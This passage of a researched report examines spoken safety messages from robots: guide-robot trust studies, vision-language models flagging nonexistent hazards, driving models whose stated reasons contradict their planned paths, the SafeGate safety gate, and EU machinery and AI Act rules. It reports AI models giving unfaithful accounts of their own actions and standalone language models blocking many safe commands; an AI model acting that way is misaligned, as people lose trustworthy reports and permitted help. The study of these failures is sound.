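| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.74 | 3.26 |

People were less satisfied when messages came every two seconds than every three (p = .038 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trust was also lower, at 3.49 compared with 3.81, but not significantly so after correction (p = .063). The more frequent messages also used more camera frames, so frequency alone may not explain the difference. The benefit of describing the route as well as the obstacles was also no longer significant after correction.

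Sighted participants complained of too many messages, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not, perhaps because they needed frequent updates to keep track of where they were. With only two such people in the study, the preference for fewer messages mainly reflects the views of people who don't need a guide dog.

Longer gaps also have a drawback, because a person walks further between messages. At one metre per second, she covers three metres in a three-second gap, so she would pass a chair 1.7 metres ahead before hearing the next message. Three seconds is still much shorter than the hazard-grading robot's 12 seconds.

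### Satisfaction, trust and a definite tone

Satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was similarly strong for all three versions. Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but the correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust. People filled in both questionnaires after the same walk, so anyone who enjoyed it may have given high marks on both. The questionnaires also overlapped, since the trust questionnaire included an item on whether the robot provided appropriate information.

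The correlation also doesn't show that the robot deserved the trust, because the researchers did not count how many messages were correct. In the two versions that included the route, including the one people rated most highly, the robot sometimes announced nonexistent turns. A participant who noticed a mismatch between the robot's words and its movement was less satisfied, so errors could lower ratings when people detected them. But a person who can't see the hallway may detect few of them.

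The two blind or visually impaired participants both said they trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". The model had little basis for sounding less certain, because its instructions didn't mention what the detector could miss. "Path clear, but I can't detect walls" is only seven words and would have fit the length limit, but the model could produce that warning reliably only if the designers told it about the detector's limits.

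### Hazards that are not there

The guide dog's language model worked from a list of detected objects. Vision-language models can analyze a camera image directly, so they can describe hazards that no detector was built to find. But they also report hazards that do not exist. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025) found that models sometimes described objects that were not in the image, labelled properly anchored scaffolding as unstable, and failed to tell a missing safety harness from one worn correctly.

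Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why this happens using 355 pairs of images in which the same worker appeared either near an excavator or far from it. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, classified each scene as hazardous or safe. Qwen labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labeled all of them hazardous.

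The models had not simply failed to see where the worker was. From their internal activity, Zhou could tell near scenes from far ones fairly well. Given one of each, the method would rank them correctly 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The error arose when the models turned this information into an answer. Zhou describes the hazard score as:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here *r* is 0 when the worker is far away and 1 when the worker is near, *b* is the average score of a far scene, Δ is how much the score rises when the worker moves near, and ε is the variation between scenes. The model outputs "hazard" whenever S is above zero. If *b* were 2 and Δ were 1, a typical far scene would score 2 and a typical near scene 3. The model would rank them correctly but label both hazardous.

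The high starting score came largely from a worker and an excavator appearing together. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen labeled only 11% of them hazardous. A worker's presence affected Qwen's scores 2.4 times as much as distance did, and InternVL's 3.2 times as much. A warning from such a model may mean little more than that a worker and a machine are in the same picture.

Adjusting Qwen's answers using its internal information about distance cut false alarms from 64% to 42% of far scenes, while it caught the same share of near scenes. This worked better than moving the threshold. Both models are small, so larger ones may do better.

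Models have also scored poorly in other tests, though some of the results are already dated. Zhou cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, both from 2023, judged whether construction scenes were safe with 53% and 48% accuracy, close to chance, before further training. Cui, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBuild-Bench*, tested newer models on more than 3,000 expert-checked images. The models had to choose the main hazard from similar alternatives or describe it in their own words, and the best overall score was near 60 out of 100. The researchers selected informative and varied images, partly by finding those that confused another model, so the score may understate performance on ordinary scenes. But a site also needs warnings about the rare hazards that this selection favours.

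### A reason that did not drive the action

A robot may describe its surroundings correctly and still give a false account of its own behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the action, and plausible if it sounds convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent and persuasive explanation can be unfaithful.

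Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to stop for yellow safety vests. It stops for a vest beside a pallet, but says "stopping for pallet". A worker who hears this may expect the robot to stop for the next pallet, and she has no warning that it might not stop for a visitor in a grey coat. Someone could expose the error by removing the pallet and checking whether the robot still stops.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own answers on the premise that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. It concludes that the explanations do help. They were about answers to questions, however, whereas a robot's explanation also has to match its movement.

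Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested whether the text written by models that plan a car's path matches the scene and the path. Before planning the path, each model wrote a description of the scene, its next move and a reason for that move. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked five links between the scene, the text and the path. In a trial of 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of human judges about 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

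| Training of the driving model | All five links consistent | Path matched the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples of driving | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Then rewarded for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Rewarded for accurate paths and consistent reasons | 61.4% | 71.1% |

These figures come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany. Rewarding consistency made the planned paths about 4% less accurate than rewarding accuracy alone, and almost three in ten paths still did not match the stated reason.

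The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, responded appropriately to the hazard in its stated reasoning in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It did both, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 4.6%. The best model did so in 7.6%, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages fit a rise from three scenes to five. None of the models had trained on artificially edited images, so Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication rather than a measure of driving ability.

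In one edited scene with a cyclist, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing. If a car displayed such a message to a pedestrian, the message would be a false all-clear much like the one in the Leeds simulator. Even "I am stopping" is dependable only if the brakes trigger the message, because a language model can write it when the robot has not begun slowing.

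Checking the sentence against the planned movement would catch such contradictions. It would not prove that the model acted for the stated reason, because a model can choose a path in some other way and then produce a reason that fits. *LM-X* (2026) describes a robot-control model that reports its progress, the next event it expects and its uncertainty with every action. These reports are easier to check than a free-form explanation, but the paper acknowledges that the model may base them on misleading cues, such as whether a hand is visible.

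Designers can reduce the problem by giving the language model the robot's records to translate. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports that an assistive robot gave accurate explanations, provided that its internal models used terms that made sense in English. If the planner has recorded that a drawer is locked, the language model can report that without guessing why the robot stopped. But the explanation will still be wrong if the drawer is unlocked.

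Faithfulness matters partly because people act on reasons they can't verify, as they did when a robot falsely claimed to know the closest exit.

### Assessing hazards before the task starts

A language model can also look for hazards before a robot moves, when there is more time to catch its mistakes. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a framework that does this in six stages. The table applies SafeGate to one of the paper's sample commands, "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", with invented details.

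| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A language model lists possible hazards and missing information | The coffee could scald her, and her age is unknown |
| 2 | The system matches each hazard to a template written by people | Carrying a hot liquid |
| 3 | Fixed rules authorise the task, ask a question or refuse | Ask how old she is |
| 4 | If the rules authorise the task, the system fills in the template's conditions | Keep the cup upright, and hand it over only when she is seated |
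| 5 | Software checks the plan against the conditions | Reject a plan that hands over the cup while she is standing |
| 6 | A monitor checks the conditions as the robot works | Halt if the cup tips |

In stage 1, the model checks the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person. At each level it checks for physical injury, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers the robot might leave behind, such as an object someone could trip over. The templates draw on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots.

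The conditions take three forms. An invariant must stay true throughout the task, a guard must be true before a particular action, and an abort condition must never become true. When the monitor detects a violation, it halts the robot, blocks all further actions, and records which condition failed. The robot could then announce "stopped: cup tilting" in fixed words tied to a measured state, even though a language model first suggested the hazard.

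The researchers tested the first three stages on 230 invented commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models working from a single prompt, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands or plans against safety constraints.

| | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
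| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Could not ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Could not ask |

SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, although its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 4%. The same researchers wrote the first templates and built the benchmark, so the templates may suit these commands better than those of a real household. Asking was the correct response to ambiguous commands, but SafeGate asked about only 28.3% of them. The two language models asked far more often, but they held up many safe commands.

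SafeGate handles invented hazards better than omitted ones. If the language model invents a hazard, the robot may ask an unnecessary question or refuse a safe task. If the model omits a real hazard, no template or condition covers it, the monitor doesn't check for it, and the rules authorise the task by default. A message such as "all safety conditions met" could then be true but misleading, because it would cover only the hazards the model identified.

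*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) also applies fixed rules to a language model's judgement. The language model compares each instruction with a map of the home and scores it for ambiguity, missing objects and contradictions. An instruction to go to a piano that isn't there might score 0.9 for missing objects and zero for the rest. Missing objects count for 40% of the total, so the overall risk would be only 0.36, low enough for the robot to ask a question. But a separate limit of 0.8 for missing objects makes the robot refuse. The rules are predictable, but they depend on the language model's scores.

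People can also review the model's suggestions. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, used ChatGPT to find gaps in a robot's knowledge of hazards in places such as a lunar habitat. It made many suggestions but often had difficulty turning them into usable changes, so one researcher narrowed them to two to five at each step. This kind of review is practical before a mission, but nobody can check each sentence this way while a robot is passing a worker in an aisle.

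### What researchers have measured about over-trust

There is much less evidence on whether people trust these robots too much. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models, found in a July 2025 search. It lists over-trust as one of eleven main challenges. It argues that personalised, humanlike conversation makes people quicker to trust a robot, and that a confident manner can hide the robot's uncertainty.

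The review gives no rate of over-trust, and it classifies the studies by nine kinds of measure, none of which is over-trust or calibration. Safety is one of the nine, but Wang and colleagues report that this usually means perceived safety. Most of the evidence comes from short studies, which can't show whether people check a robot less after months of mostly correct messages.

In some of the studies in the review, an experimenter could approve the language model's sentences before the robot spoke them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means participants may never hear the robot's worst mistakes. Their trust could be justified in the laboratory but too high for the same robot working alone.

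To measure over-trust, researchers would need to record each sentence the robot spoke, what its sensors detected, what was really there and what the person did next. In the guide-dog study, they would have had to mark every "path clear" as true or false and note whether the person slowed down or reached out a hand.

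## What do standards and laws require a robot to tell people?

European Union law requires machines to give certain warnings in a form people can understand. It rarely requires these warnings to be accurate, and its general safety requirements don't require manufacturers to test them on users. From 20 January 2027, some robots that learn new behaviour must also tell their operators what they are going to do and why.

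### Why warnings come last

ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, sets an order for reducing risk. *3-step Method*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer Keyence, lists the steps as inherently safe design, then safeguards, then information for use. A summary of the current edition, ISO (2010), lists signals, markings and handbooks as information for use. A draft of the next edition, ISO (2025), also lists warnings and pictograms.

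A designer who wants to stop a robot from hitting workers at the end of an aisle would first try to route it away from the crossing, or make it lighter and slower. She would then add a scanner that stops the robot when someone is in its path. She would consider a spoken warning, such as "vehicle approaching", only after that.

ISO (2003) explained in an earlier edition that protection built into a machine is likely to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail and people may not follow the information they are given. In the Hertfordshire experiment, for example, some people did not respond to warnings even when the robot was polite.

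An invented example shows what a warning can add. A worker is in a robot's path 1,000 times. The automatic stop works 99% of the time, and she acts on 75% of the warnings she hears.

| Protection | Occasions when nothing protects her |
|---|---|
| Warning alone, always sounded | 250 |
| Automatic stop alone | 10 |
| Stop, plus a warning from a separate sensor that always detects her | 2.5 |
| Stop, plus a warning from the same scanner, which causes every failure of the stop | 10 |

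The warning is worth adding if it works when the stop fails, but replacing the stop with the warning would leave her unprotected 25 times as often.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, legally requires manufacturers to follow a similar order: eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, take protective measures against the risks they can't eliminate, and then inform users of those that remain. A message may therefore supplement a protective stop but not replace it. Even an emergency stop button must be a backup to other safeguards.

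Some rules require that, before a machine starts, either the operator can confirm that nobody is in the danger zone or the controls prevent it from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning that leaves people time to get away or prevent the start. For mobile machines, this warning rule applies only to reversing.

Remote-controlled machines that could hit or crush people must have a way to signal their movements or to protect people. The manufacturer must still follow the general order of risk reduction, even though this rule, read alone, seems to allow a beeper instead of a sensor. Autonomous mobile machines do not have the option of only signaling their movements, and must operate in a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

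### What ISO 10218 covers

ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 of the 2025 edition covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the information people need to operate and maintain it. Many of the lights and signs around a robot arm therefore depend on the company that installs it.

*ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American standards institute ANSI, describes the standard's rules on operating modes. People should be able to choose the mode with a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch. Each position should be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode. Access codes can replace the selector.

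A selector like this is an unusually dependable indicator because the same switch sets and displays the mode. It could still show the wrong mode if the wiring failed, but no software has to interpret a scene or compose a sentence. However, it informs only the person at the controls, not a worker walking past.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* advises companies that use robots to read the "Information for Use" section of Part 2. Workers may have trouble getting access to it because the standards bodies charge for the full text.

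Part 1 excludes service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a robot that guides shoppers. A pallet-carrying robot is closer to a driverless truck than to a robot arm, and driverless trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4.

The United States adopted an earlier edition of ISO 10218 as its national standard, ANSI R15.06. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that a version based on the new edition was due in 2025. American and European manufacturers of robot arms therefore work from closely related standards, although the EU's rule on planned actions does not apply in the United States.

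### Robots that must explain their plans

The new rule on planned actions is in the ergonomics section of the Machinery Regulation. It covers machines that operate with some autonomy and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures. The machines must also communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way operators can understand.

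DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must apply the older Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and the new Regulation from the next day. Sellers can keep supplying machines lawfully placed on the market before that day, so warehouses may have robots without this feature for years.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", but one of its introductory paragraphs describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. That description clearly fits a robot that changes its behaviour as it works. It is less clear whether it fits a robot whose software stops learning once the manufacturer has trained it. It probably does not fit a robot that follows hand-written rules, even though a worker beside that robot needs just as much to know where it will turn.

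The rule also covers only operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. Anyone in the danger zone is an "exposed person". An order picker crossing the robot's aisle is therefore an exposed person but not an operator, so the robot doesn't have to tell her its plans. Other rules protect her, including the requirement to detect people or keep them out.

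Requiring a robot to give a reason is more demanding than requiring a signal, because an indicator light can show that a robot is about to turn left but can't explain why. A manufacturer might use a language model to write the explanation, but the driving models described earlier often gave reasons that did not match their planned paths. The rule requires explanations to be comprehensible but does not explicitly require them to be true.

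### Given, understood, accurate or tested?

The Machinery Regulation has several rules on messages, and they set different requirements:

| Message | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Planned actions, for operators | Not mentioned | Comprehensible |
| Information needed to control a machine | Not mentioned | Unambiguous, easily understood and not so much that it overloads the operator |
| Warning of a dangerous fault in an unsupervised machine | The operator must be able to check that the warning device works | Unambiguous and easily perceived |
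| Warnings of remaining risks | Not mentioned | Preferably symbols; any words in a language users easily understand |
| Information for the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine | Must give "a complete and accurate view" | Not mentioned in this rule |

Only the information given to the supervisor, who may be in another room, is explicitly required to be accurate. She must receive an accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and an alert when a dangerous situation needs her attention. The machine can't operate unless the supervisory function is active. Because she doesn't have to watch all the time, she depends on the alerts, and she may not get one if the machine fails to recognise a hazard.

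Being able to test a warning device protects people much less than accurate warnings do. A test button can show that the speaker works, but not that the robot will warn people when a forklift approaches.

None of these rules requires testing a robot's messages with users. The Regulation does require manufacturers to test every lifting machine before use, generally with 25% more than its maximum load if it is powered. A robot that lifts pallets would have to pass this test, but nobody would have to check whether workers know which path "path clear" refers to. Manufacturers still need some basis for claiming that their messages are comprehensible, and testing them on workers would be a good one.

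Other requirements may cover accuracy indirectly. Errors in a machine's control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the manufacturer must allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the Leeds experiment on misleading car signals, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it couldn't predict people would act on a false all-clear.

The Regulation also requires some robots to keep records that could reveal such errors. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must store data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. The Regulation gives workers and researchers no right to see the data, which may not include spoken messages.

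### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with over-trust. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

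Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act covering products to which most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its section on human oversight.

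| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the rule on planned actions |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14, for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14, for high-risk AI in regulated products whose own laws don't replace it |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

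*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Having all the requirements in one law should save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. But the Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months without an explicit rule on automation bias, and the Commission's wording will determine how strict the eventual rule is.

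Even a faithful copy of Article 14 might do little to reduce automation bias. It would aim to make people aware of the bias, but training did not prevent it in the studies described earlier. The more concrete powers to disregard and stop a system help only if the person notices that something is wrong. The Machinery Regulation already directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That seems the safer principle for a robot that moves among workers, because people readily become complacent.

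The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's rule on training. Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could comply by running a course, even if some workers still misunderstood the robot's messages. On a literal reading, the amended Act doesn't apply this duty to high-risk AI in machinery, although other workplace laws may require training.

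### A robot that announces "safe to approach"

Suppose a self-driving warehouse robot stops at a packing station and says "safe to approach", and a worker walks up to unload it. The rules described here neither require nor specifically forbid this message. Because the manufacturer chose to add it, the manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider what happens when the message is wrong. Walking up to the robot would not be misuse, since the worker would be acting on the message.

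A robot that announces hazards or its safety status still needs the same safeguards. It must detect a person or work in a protected zone, and its protective devices must prevent dangerous parts from starting while the person is within reach. Its control system must also prevent the robot from starting unexpectedly.

The wording may also be a problem. "Safe to approach" could mean that the robot will stay still, or that no forklift is coming and nothing will fall from the shelf above. The robot's controls can support only the first meaning, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the message is unambiguous. The message also doesn't explain what the robot will do next, which the rule on planned actions may require.

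It is less certain whether the voice counts as a safety component under the AI Act. The amended Act includes AI whose failure would endanger people and excludes AI used only for convenience or user assistance. The manufacturer could argue that the voice is not a safety component because the automatic stop protects the worker whatever the voice says. That argument is reasonable for the robot's own movements, but it fails if the message leads her into the path of a forklift, which the robot's stop does not control. Even if the voice counts, it is high-risk only when the product also needs an independent safety assessment.

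A better message would be "Stopped. Press green to restart," provided the robot can't move until the worker presses the button. The software could allow this message only while the controls are holding the robot still, and an engineer could test this before the robot leaves the factory. The worker would still have to look for forklifts, but the robot would not have told her there were none.
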